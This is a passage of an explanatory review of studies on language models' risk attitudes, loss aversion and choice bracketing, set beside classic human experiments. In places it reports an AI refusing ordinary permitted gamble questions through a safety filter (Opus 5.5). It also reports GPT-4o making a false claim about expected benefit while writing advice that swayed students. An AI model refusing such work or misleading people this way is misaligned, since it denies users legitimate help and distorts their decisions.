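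The lack of room to reason cannot fully explain this result, since the prompt states the expected returns and a risk-neutral model only has to pick the larger one. The investment setting may matter more. Investment textbooks teach readers to weigh return against standard deviation, and newer models with room to reason also depart most from risk neutrality when the question is about investing.

### The price of a 20-token gamble

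A certainty equivalent measures risk attitude more directly than λ does, because it doesn't require assuming a theory of how the model values outcomes. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of recent models so far, and it uses certainty equivalents. Most of the team work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

Their basic gamble pays 20 tokens of make-believe currency or nothing, with equal chances. The alternative is a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers gave a model each of these eleven choices 50 times and fitted a curve to how often it took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that always gambles when offered 7 tokens, always takes 9, and takes 8 half the time has a certainty equivalent of 8.

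The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give about 7.5, so GPT-4.1 valued the gamble much as their median student would have. The trend across versions was less regular for the smaller OpenAI models, with GPT-5.4 nano as low as 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were close to risk-neutral.

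Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10, it can do either. If it takes the sure 10, its choices switch between 9 and 10, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5.

The gamble has no losing outcome, so λ does not affect these figures. GPT-4.1 showed no loss aversion in the experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, yet here it gave up about a quarter of the expected value for certainty. Caution about gains can also make bracketing matter, so a λ near 1 does not rule out an effect of bracketing.

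The newest models were also remarkably stable. The researchers tried 37 ways of writing the same question and 31 added sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday." Leaving out the most variable fifth of the estimates, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens across these rewordings, and by 0.95 depending on which option came first. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the figures measure variation, so higher numbers mean less stability.)

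#### Larger stakes

A model that is risk neutral over 20 tokens may not be risk neutral over large sums. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models didn't have to calculate it.

GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble's expected value was 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it valued the gamble at about 8% less than its expected value. This discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. At the higher stakes, Sonnet 5 would have accepted about 7.6 million dollars in place of an even chance of 5 or 15 million. A person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would require about 8.7 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and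 Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

GPT-5.6 shows hardly any caution about small sums and more about sums large enough to change a life. This roughly fits Bernoulli's theory, unlike people's refusals of small bets. It isn't clear why the models show this pattern. They may have learned it from human writing, or safety training may have made them careful when a lot is at stake.

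#### Choosing for someone else

An agent usually acts for a person, and some models are more cautious when acting for someone else. The researchers repeated the 20-token gamble and told each model that the tokens were for itself, for a person or for another AI. When the tokens were for someone else, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
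|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

When choosing on a person's behalf, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the expected value. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people are risk averse and would probably want some caution. When the researchers added that each token was worth 10 dollars to the person, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6's didn't change.

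### The two Claude exceptions

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios. Six were about human affairs, such as medicine and farming, and seven were about matters that affect an AI, such as its energy budget. Most models were nearly risk-neutral in almost all of the scenarios, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13.

In one scenario, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one that returns either 12% or 2% a year. This was the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse too. In one reply, Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher expected return, but chose the guaranteed one because pensions are fixed promises and a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily recover. It added that in reality it would rather mix the funds or spread the money across several managers.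 It therefore distinguished taking the risk alone from taking it as part of a portfolio, although the question allowed only one fund or the other.

In another scenario, the stake was the share of decisions the model itself could make without human review. It could choose a fixed share or a gamble with equal chances of 80% and 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated an average of 45% and took the gamble over a certain 34%. Opus 5 refused it even when the certain share was only 14%, and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." This reply isn't evidence of risk aversion in the economic sense, because a chooser who doesn't want more of something has no reason to gamble for it, whatever their attitude to risk.

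Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question where the tokens were for itself and 69% of those where they were for a person. The refusals seem to depend on wording. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions.

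Mikaelson and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that Opus 5.5 is more extremely risk averse. The model's refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, and they occurred on up to a third of calls even for some gambles presented without a story. Declining to answer isn't the same as choosing the safe option, so the model's risk attitude remains unmeasured.

### Why newer models follow expected value

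According to Mikaelson and colleagues, newer models are more stable and more risk-neutral because they are more likely to calculate the expected value and act on it. The expected value doesn't change with the wording of the question.

In a comparison of an older and a newer model from each of seven families, the newer model departed from expected value less often in every family except GLM. The story around a gamble also had less effect on newer models. It shifted the certainty equivalents of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 to 13 of 21 situations, but those of their successors in at most one situation, the pension fund.

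The researchers then had two other language models read the replies, including all 13,538 that went against expected value. Most of the older models had usually calculated expected value correctly even when they chose the option where it was lower, but they based their choice on the scenario instead. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6.

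A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, so this evidence supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Their results also show that models can be stable without being risk-neutral. In some scenarios, the bad outcome crossed a stated threshold, such as the point at which a bridge would have to close. Models that chose the safe option in those scenarios kept choosing it however the researchers reworded the question. A model may be stable because it follows one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

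### Beyond stated lotteries

None of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles involved a loss, so they provide no estimate of λ for GPT-5.6 or Opus 5. The gambles also all had even odds, so they don't show whether these models overweight small probabilities, as people do. Overweighting matters for agents because their worst failures are often unlikely.

A model's lottery choices may also not predict how it behaves elsewhere. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared three measures of risk attitude in 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The measures were lottery choices, questionnaires about willingness to take risks, and replies to real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model judged which replies were riskier. The questionnaires predicted how risky a model's advice would be, but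 the lottery choices did not, so a model that is risk-neutral in lotteries may still give cautious advice. In an experiment with 254 people, questionnaire answers also predicted which advice they preferred, while lottery choices did not.

Games show differences between models that lotteries might miss. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. When all six players at a table were copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 chose to put money in on about 45% of hands, while the most cautious models did so on about 20%. When they raised the minimum bet from 1% to 20% of a player's starting chips, most models did so on fewer hands, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

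These differences may not reflect attitudes to risk, because a player that folds often may just rate its cards lower. A risk-neutral model that misjudges its odds can therefore look risk-averse or risk-seeking. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) proposes separating risk attitude from risk perception by measuring how a model's decisions vary with the risk it perceives, whether or not that perception is accurate.

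### Copying published biases

Psychologists have written extensively about loss aversion, and many of those texts are in models' training data. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether exposure to such text makes a model show loss aversion, even when the text describes it as a bias.

In one study, researchers told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version, most people refused once the possible loss reached $4. In the other, most accepted even a loss of $6. The models then faced the same bets. Qwen's loss aversion, λ, was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.93 after the second, while GPT-4o's was about 1.24 and 1.07. The stated number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made no difference.

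In another study, the models read the abstract of a real meta-analysis of loss aversion. GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79 after reading the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports a mean λ of 1.96 and treats the extra weight on losses as disproportionate. Its λ was 1.04 after reading the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who found almost no loss aversion in the same data. When it read the full papers, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17.

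With no paper, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih read this as slight loss aversion, but it is more likely another effect of ties. They estimated λ by dividing the 6-dollar win by the smallest loss the model refused and by the largest it accepted, then averaging the two results. A chooser with no loss aversion who accepts a loss of 5 dollars but declines the even bet of 6 against 6 scores (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.1. So GPT-4o's choices, like GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent of 9.49, are about what we would expect from a risk-neutral chooser who declines ties.

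The results with real abstracts may overstate the copying, because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and a model that follows the paper's findings may just be following that instruction. The study with the invented experiment is better evidence, since its description includes no such instruction. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together in one reply, the copying remained only for the even bet, where it did not lower expected value.

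Yechiam and Tarabeih put the text in the prompt, so they did not show that papers in the training data have the same effect. But that possibility matters for any test of bracketing that uses a famous problem. Samuelson's bet and many of the standard experiments appear in papers and textbooks, usually with what people chose and an explanation of their mistake. A model that refuses one bet and accepts a hundred might be repeating the story of Samuelson's colleague, and one that chooses consistently might be repeating the textbook's correction. The experimenter would then learn what the model remembers, but little about how it groups risks.

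Changing the amounts and setting of a well-known bet makes a model less likely to answer from memory. If its answers to the original and disguised versions differ greatly, that would suggest it recognised the original. The disguised bet also has to be one where the model's choice could depend on whether it judges bets singly or together. If a model's loss aversion (λ) is 1.04, almost any bet borrowed from research on people will be attractive enough for it to accept either way.

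### Where the bracket can still matter

Bracketing makes no difference to a risk-neutral chooser whose goal is the total payoff, so it should not change GPT-5.6's choices between small, clearly stated gambles. Several other recent models are also nearly risk-neutral on such gambles.

When a model is cautious on a person's behalf, bracketing can change its choice. Kimi K3 valued the 20-token gamble at 7.76 tokens when it chose for a person. Suppose this caution comes from a utility of x^0.73, which gives that value, and the person faces two such gambles on separate coins, each with a sure 8 tokens as the alternative. If the model judges the gambles one at a time, it takes the sure amount twice, for 16 tokens in total. If it judges them together, it values the pair at about 17.7 tokens and takes both gambles. GPT-5.6 would take both gambles either way, because it values each at more than 8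 tokens.

The same can happen when a normally risk-neutral model handles millions of dollars or a pension fund, so a test with a few tokens cannot show how it would bracket those larger decisions. An experimenter first has to measure the model's attitude to single gambles with the same stakes, setting and beneficiary as the combined choice.

Even a model that is risk-neutral about money may need to bracket broadly if its user's goal isn't just to have as much money as possible. A pension fund that must pay 50 million dollars next year loses more from falling 5 million short than it gains from having 5 million to spare. Whether one investment is too risky for the fund depends on what its other investments are likely to return. A model that maximises the expected return of each investment separately can leave the fund unable to pay.

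## One gamble or many: repeated-play tests

A repeated-play test offers the same gamble once or several times and compares how often people accept. The version that researchers later gave to language models comes from Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*. They offered people an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500. Only 43% accepted one play, but 63% accepted five. The possible totals after five plays are:

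| Wins | Total (dollars) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2,500 | 1/32 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/32 |
| 2 | +2,500 | 10/32 |
| 3 | +5,000 | 10/32 |
| 4 | +7,500 | 5/32 |
| 5 | +10,000 | 1/32 |

Someone who takes all five plays loses money only 1 time in 32. If they value money linearly apart from loss aversion, one play scores 1,000 − 250λ, so they refuse it only if λ is above 4. The five plays together score about 3,828 − 78λ, so they refuse those only if λ is above 49. The bracket therefore affects the choice of anyone with λ between 4 and 49, a much wider range than the 2 to 3 for two plays of Samuelson's bet.

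But a λ above 4 is unusual. Even with Tversky and Kahneman's exponents and probability weights, a person refuses one play only if λ is above about 3.1, and the median student in their study had a λ of 2.25. Many of the 57% who refused must have been unusually loss averse or had some other reason, such as not having 500 dollars to spare. The 37% who refused five plays are even harder to explain if they had worked out the totals, because hardly anyone weighs losses 49 times as heavily as gains. Some may have disliked gambling or feared owing 2,500 dollars, but many had probably not worked out the totals.

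Redelmeier and Tversky also singled out one gamble from a larger set, and people tended to judge it on its own. Physicians also made different choices when they considered cases one at a time than when they considered them as a group.

The basic effect of repetition has replicated well. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies in which people were more willing to take a favourable gamble with possible losses when they could play it several times.

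### Showing people the totals

People find five plays even more attractive when they see the possible totals with their probabilities, as in the table above. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) found that many people who declined a series of plays accepted it once they saw the distribution of totals. They also varied how much a person could lose on a single play while keeping the distribution of totals the same. People's choices still depended on the single-play loss, which should not matter to someone who considers only the total.

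Webb and Shu repeated the display experiment with favourable gambles. One of their gambles had a 10% chance of winning 75 cents and a 90% chance of losing 1 cent, and people could take 90 plays of it or a sure 3 dollars. The 90 plays are worth about 6 dollars on average. People chose such gambles 34% of the time when given the odds and the number of plays in words, and 72% of the time when shown the distribution of totals.

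Part of that increase occurred because Webb and Shu, like Benartzi and Thaler, left out totals with less than a 1% chance of occurring, which included the largest losses. When they displayed every total for one of the gambles, 65% of people took it, compared with 77% for the shortened display.

In a second experiment, with 291 people, Webb and Shu tested whether making the number of plays vivid was enough to get people to take favourable gambles. Some people saw a picture with one block of coloured dots for each play, showing the odds of winning and losing. They took the favourable gambles 53% of the time, compared with 63% for people who read only a description and 78% for people who saw the totals over all 120 plays. The difference between the picture and the description could have been due to chance. People seem to have needed to see the totals, because a reminder that there were 120 plays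 did not lead them to work the totals out.

*Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (Moher and Koehler, 2010) distinguishes presenting several decisions together from presenting their combined outcomes, two things that earlier experiments had often changed at once. The distinction is also useful for language models, because a model that sees five bets in one message may or may not add them up. A reasoning model can calculate a distribution of totals that most people could not work out in their heads, so seeing the combined outcomes might affect it less.

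### The test on language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, gave the Redelmeier and Tversky bet to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in Chinese and with amounts in yuan. They added eight other bets with the same expected value of 750 yuan and winning probabilities from 10% to 90%. Each model answered 100 times about each bet played once and 100 times about it played five times. The researchers asked every question in a new conversation and varied the order of the outcomes and answer options.

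This produced 3,600 replies, of which the researchers kept 3,587. Most of the 13 they discarded were in the wrong format. In at least one of these, the model asked whether the bet would be played once or several times, which a broad bracketer would want to know.

Across all nine bets, the models accepted 80.35% of single plays and 89.56% of the offers of five plays. For the coin bet alone, Zhou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Scout, with 100 replies for each version. The acceptance rates were:

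| Chooser | One play | Five plays |
|---|---|---|
| People (Redelmeier and Tversky) | 43% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.85% | 95.92% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 84% |

Three of the four models accepted five plays of the coin bet more often than one, as people do. GPT-4 always accepted, so its answers can't be used to tell whether it judges the plays one at a time or together.

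Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are more willing than people to take risks. But the human figures come from a 1992 American journal article and are for bets in dollars, while the models could lose 500 yuan, or about 70 dollars. People might also accept more often if they had less to lose. The comparison between one play and five is more reliable, because the model, the stakes per play and the rest of the wording are the same.

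#### GPT-4 and the other eight bets

GPT-4 did respond to the number of plays on the other bets. Zhou and colleagues' regression implies that it accepted about 74% of single-play offers and 87% of five-play offers across all nine bets. Since it always accepted the coin bet, its average acceptance rate on the other eight must have risen from about 71% to 85%.

Loss aversion alone cannot explain why GPT-4 accepted a single coin toss every time but often refused the other bets. In all nine bets, the possible win adds 1,000 yuan to the expected value and the possible loss subtracts 250. If value is linear in money and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, each bet is worth 1,000 − 250λ, so a chooser should accept all of them or refuse all of them. GPT-4 must have responded to something else, perhaps a high chance of losing or a large possible loss.

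Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 accepted fewer bets than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had trained it to avoid risky answers. This explanation doesn't fit the coin bet, which GPT-4 accepted more often than GPT-3.5 did.

The bets look equally good as single plays with linear value, but five plays of them differ greatly:

| Bet (yuan) | Chance of losing, one play | Chance of losing overall, five plays | λ needed to refuse five plays together |
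|---|---|---|---|
| 10%: win 10,000; 90%: lose 278 | 90% | 59% | 5.6 |
| 50%: win 2,000; 50%: lose 500 | 50% | 3% | 49 |
| 90%: win 1,111; 10%: lose 2,500 | 10% | 8% | 23 |

A loss-averse chooser who adds up the plays should thus change their mind most readily about the coin bet and least readily about the 10% chance of 10,000 yuan. A model that has only learned that repeated bets are better might show a similar increase in acceptance for every bet. An experimenter could use this difference to tell calculation from a rule of thumb, but would need a model that refuses many single plays of each bet.

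### Why the models might have refused one play

The refusals are surprising given the estimates of loss aversion in models. If its value function is linear, a model should refuse one play of the coin bet only when its loss-aversion coefficient λ is above 4. Marks and Vollberg found values no higher than 1.59 in the models they tested, yet Llama 4 Scout refused 53% of the time.

The most likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues told the models to make decisions as a person would. They also asked for a brief explanation of each choice. They had first tried plainer prompts, such as asking the model to decide whether to take the bet, but the models often refused to answer, gave one-sided replies or chose without giving reasons.

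A model told to respond like a human may have been predicting what a person would say, perhaps from published accounts of this experiment, regardless of its own attitude to risk. Researchers could measure how much of the effect depends on the instruction to imitate a person by running the same bets with an instruction to earn as much as possible for a user, and again with no instruction about whom to imitate.

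The instructions alone cannot explain the answers, since the models still had to distinguish a question about one play from a question about five. A full narrow bracketer who refuses one play would refuse five as well. If the answers were the models' own choices, they are evidence against full narrow bracketing. They are not evidence of a mistake, because Samuelson's theorem requires a strict condition on wealth. If the models were imitating people, their answers at least reflect the fact that the number of plays matters to people.

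In both cases, the researchers had already grouped the five plays together. A typical question described the coin bet and asked, "Suppose you have the chance to gamble five times. Would you take part?" The model gave one yes or no for the whole series. The results show that models respond to this grouping in the question, but not whether they would group the plays themselves. The wording also doesn't say whether the player can stop early, an option that would make the series more attractive.

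### The reasons DeepSeek-R1 gave

Zhou and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answer the questions, and then used GPT-4o to group DeepSeek-R1's stated reasons into themes. For single plays, the themes were expected value, risk tolerance, loss aversion, and the appeal of a large but unlikely prize. For five plays, they were the expected total, the balance between risk and return, the way results even out over several plays, and the chance that one large win would cover the losses.

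DeepSeek-R1 could combine the plays when the question gave the number of plays. For a bet with a 20% chance of winning 5,000 yuan and an 80% chance of losing 313, it calculated an expected total of 3,748 yuan over five plays and a 32.8% chance of losing all five, for a total loss of 1,565 yuan. These figures are correct. Webb and Shu's subjects seem not to have made this kind of calculation.

Zhou and colleagues take the themes as evidence that models use expected value for repeated plays and more human-like rules of thumb for single ones. The themes don't support such a clear division, because expected value came first in both lists. The researchers also gave GPT-4o risk preference and expected returns as examples of what to look for, so it isn't surprising that it found both.

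DeepSeek-R1 defended accepting a single play of a bet by saying it would be profitable in the long run, although the question offered only one play. Someone who expects to meet many similar bets elsewhere could reasonably argue this way, and would be bracketing broadly without being prompted to. But textbooks often explain expected value as a long-run average, so the model may just have been repeating a familiar phrase.

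### How a model's advice can change people's choices

The other experiments by Zhou and colleagues tested people, using advice that GPT-4o had written. In one scenario, which resembled Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, one plan would save 200 of 600 people for certain, and the other had a 40% chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save no one. As in earlier research, students favored the risky plan more when choosing for 100 outbreaks than for one.

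In a further experiment, 460 students read either a neutral description of a plan or an argument by GPT-4o against the usual human preference before choosing. For a single outbreak, GPT-4o argued for the risky plan because it would save 240 people on average. Reading this argument roughly tripled the odds that a student would lean further towards that plan. For 100 outbreaks, GPT-4o argued for the certain plan because its results were stable, which cut the odds of leaning further towards the risky plan by more than half.

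In its advice about 100 outbreaks, GPT-4o falsely claimed that the certain plan would maximise the expected benefit in the long run. That plan saves 40 fewer people per outbreak on average, and if the outbreaks are independent, the risky plan has about a 91% chance of saving more people overall. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to argue for the certain plan, so its answer isn't evidence of what it would recommend if left to choose. But the result does show that a model's text can draw people away from the option that looks better when they consider all the outbreaks together, even when the question states the number of outbreaks.

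### Offers that arrive one at a time

An agent often meets risks one at a time, without being asked to consider them together. To test whether it would do so on its own, an experimenter could tell it at the start of a job that it will receive five offers for the same user, each decided by an independent coin flip, and that it will learn the results only after the last decision. Each offer would then arrive in a separate message asking only whether to accept it. Withholding the results prevents earlier outcomes from influencing later decisions.

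The earlier example of Kimi K3, with a utility of x^0.73 and a choice between a sure 8 tokens and an even chance of 20, would suit this test. If the model judges each of the five offers alone, it takes the sure amount every time, for a total of 40 tokens. But five gambles judged together are worth about 48 tokens to it, so it should then take them all.

The experimenter would compare its answers in three situations:

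| What the model knows | How the offers arrive | Choice if it judges each alone | Choice if it judges all it knows about together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer only | One message | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| Five offers | One at a time | Sure amount | Gamble |
| Five offers | All in one message | Sure amount | Gamble |

A model that gambles only when all five offers are in the same message would be relying on the user to group them, whereas one that also gambles when they arrive separately would be grouping them itself, using the information it has. The experimenter should ask afterwards how many offers the model expected, because losing track of the other offers could look like narrow bracketing.

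Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, and no one seems to have published a version of it for language models. The closest human evidence is Redelmeier and Tversky's finding that people judge a gamble on its own when the experimenter singles it out from a larger set. No one seems to have repeated the one-or-five test on the leading models of late 2026.

Giving newer models the old coin bet would probably reveal little. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-5.2 took 99% of the favourable gambles, which leaves almost no room for repetition to increase that rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% and Llama 3.1 70B took 73%, so repetition could still have a visible effect. A test on a model like GPT-5.2 would need larger stakes or another setting that makes it cautious.

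Tests could also usefully vary how similar the offers are. Andrew Hunter's dissertation, *Choice Bracketing: Determinants and Mechanisms*, found that associations between choices can prompt people to consider them together. Five identical coin bets may therefore be an easy case. An agent that groups them might still fail to group a supplier's discount, a currency trade and an insurance policy, even if all three affect the same user's bank balance.

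## Several choices at once: do models add the outcomes?

A combination test presents two or more choices whose outcomes will be added, and checks whether the answers make sense together. Grouping the choices is left to the chooser, whereas a repeated-play question already presents the gambles as a group.

The best-known combination test comes from Tversky and Kahneman. In 1981 they asked people to look at both of these decisions before answering either:

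| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A: gain 240 dollars | B: 25% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars, otherwise nothing |
| Decision 2 | C: lose 750 dollars | D: 75% chance of losing 1,000 dollars, otherwise nothing |

The most popular pair of answers was A and D, which 73% of people chose. Adding the outcomes gives:

| Pair | Combined result (dollars) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
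| A and C | −510 for certain | −510 |
| A and D | 25%: +240; 75%: −760 | −510 |
| B and C | 25%: +250; 75%: −750 | −500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +1,000; 37.5%: 0; 56.25%: −1,000 | −500 |

Choosing B and C gives the same gamble as choosing A and D, but with 10 dollars more in every outcome, so A and D is a dominated choice. Ellis and Freeman recount that when Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

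Each half of the popular answer looks reasonable alone, because most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble and a gamble to a sure loss. Diminishing sensitivity is enough to produce both preferences. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, A scores 124 and B 109, while C scores −339λ and D −327λ. Adding their median probability weights reverses the first preference, though, because they inflate the 25% chance and raise B's score to 127. Loss aversion plays no part, because decision 1 contains no losses and the loss-aversion factor λ multiplies both options in decision 2 equally.

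A language model with a λ near 1 could therefore still choose the dominated pair. A risk-neutral model would avoid it without adding the outcomes together, because it would take B, which is worth 250 dollars on average, over a sure 240.

### How often people fail to add

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment at University College London with amounts in pounds. They told participants that the gains and losses from both decisions would be added to their payment.

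| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Real money, up to £10 | 53 | 28% |
| Same amounts, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Hypothetical, up to £1,000 | 48 | 54% |
| Real money, up to £10, combined results shown | 45 | 0% |

They also gave the choices to a representative sample of Americans, using the original amounts in hypothetical dollars. In that sample, 66% chose the dominated pair, A and D, when they saw two decisions, and 6% chose it when they saw the combined results. People evidently don't want A and D, so those who chose that pair cannot have added the outcomes.

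In another of their pairs of choices, no combination of answers could lose money overall, so anyone who added the outcomes would have seen no loss to avoid by gambling. People chose between a sure gain of 1,500 dollars and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or 2,100. They also chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Half took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which gave them an even chance of 500 or 1,500 dollars. The opposite answers would have given an even chance of 500 or 1,600.

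A third pair combined the same decision about a loss with an even chance of losing 500 or winning 600 dollars, which people could decline. About 50% made the dominated choice when they saw two decisions, and 29% still made it when they saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. Experimenters testing a model should therefore include a version that shows the combined results, but shouldn't assume that it will eliminate errors.

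People often failed to add the outcomes of the two decisions even when both were on one screen, and moving the decisions further apart made little difference. In the survey, people made the dominated choice in this third pair 53% of the time when both decisions were on one screen and 44% when four other tasks came between them. In a fourth pair, the figures were 36% and 43%.

Some people who bracket narrowly may choose something other than A and D because they have different preferences, so the share who choose A and D doesn't measure how many people bracket narrowly. Rabin and Weizsäcker used a statistical model to estimate preferences and bracketing together, and concluded that people made about 89% of decisions narrowly. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. When they let that attitude vary between groups, people with better mathematical skills seemed closer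 to risk-neutral, but skill had no strong link to bracketing. The same could be true of language models, whose mathematical training seems to bring their choices closer to maximizing expected value. If so, a low rate of dominated choices would be weak evidence that they add the outcomes.

### Classifying individual choosers

The 1981 pair of choices can rule out broad bracketing in a given person but not narrow bracketing, and we learn little from it about anyone who doesn't choose A and D together. Ellis and Freeman designed their experiments to fix both problems.

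In their design, each decision has several parts, and in each part the person divides a budget between options. The same part appears in different decisions, combined with different other parts. A narrow bracketer should divide the budget in that part the same way whatever the other parts are. A broad bracketer may divide it differently each time, but should choose the same total across all parts whenever the same totals are available. Both predictions are about consistency between choices, so the experimenter can test them without knowing the person's preferences.

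Ellis and Freeman used three settings: investing under risk, dividing money between people, and shopping for fictitious goods. In the shopping task, a formula converted the goods into payment, so the experimenters knew which totals were better. Across the three settings, 40% to 43% of subjects passed the test for narrow bracketing, at most 16% passed the test for broad bracketing, and roughly half failed both.

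Ellis and Freeman classified the people who failed by the theory that best described each person, giving less credit to theories that would fit almost any behaviour. Their published 2024 figures are within a point of the 2020 figures given earlier, and place 6% of subjects between narrow and broad.

### Insurance that looks like a gamble

Another kind of combination test gives people a risk and then offers them something that cancels it. Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, asked 176 people in Toulouse how much they would pay for lotteries such as an even chance of winning 10 euros. Each person valued the same lotteries in three situations:

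| Situation | Result of buying the 10-euro lottery, before its price |
|---|---|
| No other risk | An even chance of 10 euros or nothing |
| The person already wins 10 euros whenever the lottery doesn't pay | A sure gain of 10 euros |
| The person already loses 10 euros whenever the lottery pays | No gain or loss |

In the second situation, the lottery removes all uncertainty, so a risk-averse person who adds the outcomes should pay more than 5 euros. On average, people would pay only about 4.84 euros. In the third situation, they would pay about 3.68 euros, but this is harder to interpret because someone who likes to gamble over losses has a reason to pay less than 5 euros even if they add the outcomes.

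People generally paid more for a lottery that cancelled a risk than for the same lottery as a plain bet, so they noticed the hedge to some extent. But the people who were most cautious about plain bets also paid less for insurance, by about 1.31 euros in the second situation and 1.57 in the third, so they seem to have treated the insurance as another gamble.

Correlation neglect could also produce this pattern. A cautious person who adds the lottery to the existing risk, but treats the two as independent, sees a larger gamble and offers less for the lottery. Zheng and Zhou tried to prevent this mistake. They told participants that buying led to a guaranteed result, used the same colour in the illustrations for outcomes that occurred together, and required participants to calculate their final earnings correctly in an example before continuing. These precautions make correlation neglect less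 likely, though someone who can do the calculation when asked may not do it unprompted.

Zheng and Zhou also estimated how much weight each person gave to the lottery alone. The weight was zero for 28.4% of people (fully broad), one for 29.6% (fully narrow) and in between for 42%. That middle group is far larger than Ellis and Freeman's 6%. The methods may explain part of the gap. Fitting a number to each person can turn inconsistent choices into an intermediate weight, while Ellis and Freeman penalised the mixed theory for its flexibility. Zheng and Zhou still found some people whose weights were reliably in between.

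### A "narrow framing" question without any risk

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on the 1981 pair, or of whether they neglect correlation or undervalue a hedge. Judging by its labels, the closest study is *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026). It tested twelve models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 classic psychology problems. Each model answered each problem 100 times, and the study classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or other.

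Six problems concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs, such as judgments of probability. Larger and newer models tended to give more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. For example, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were human-like on five of the six preference problems and rational on all ten belief problems.

One preference problem carries the label "narrow framing", and the four leading models answered it as follows:

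| Model | Human-like | Rational | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 100% |

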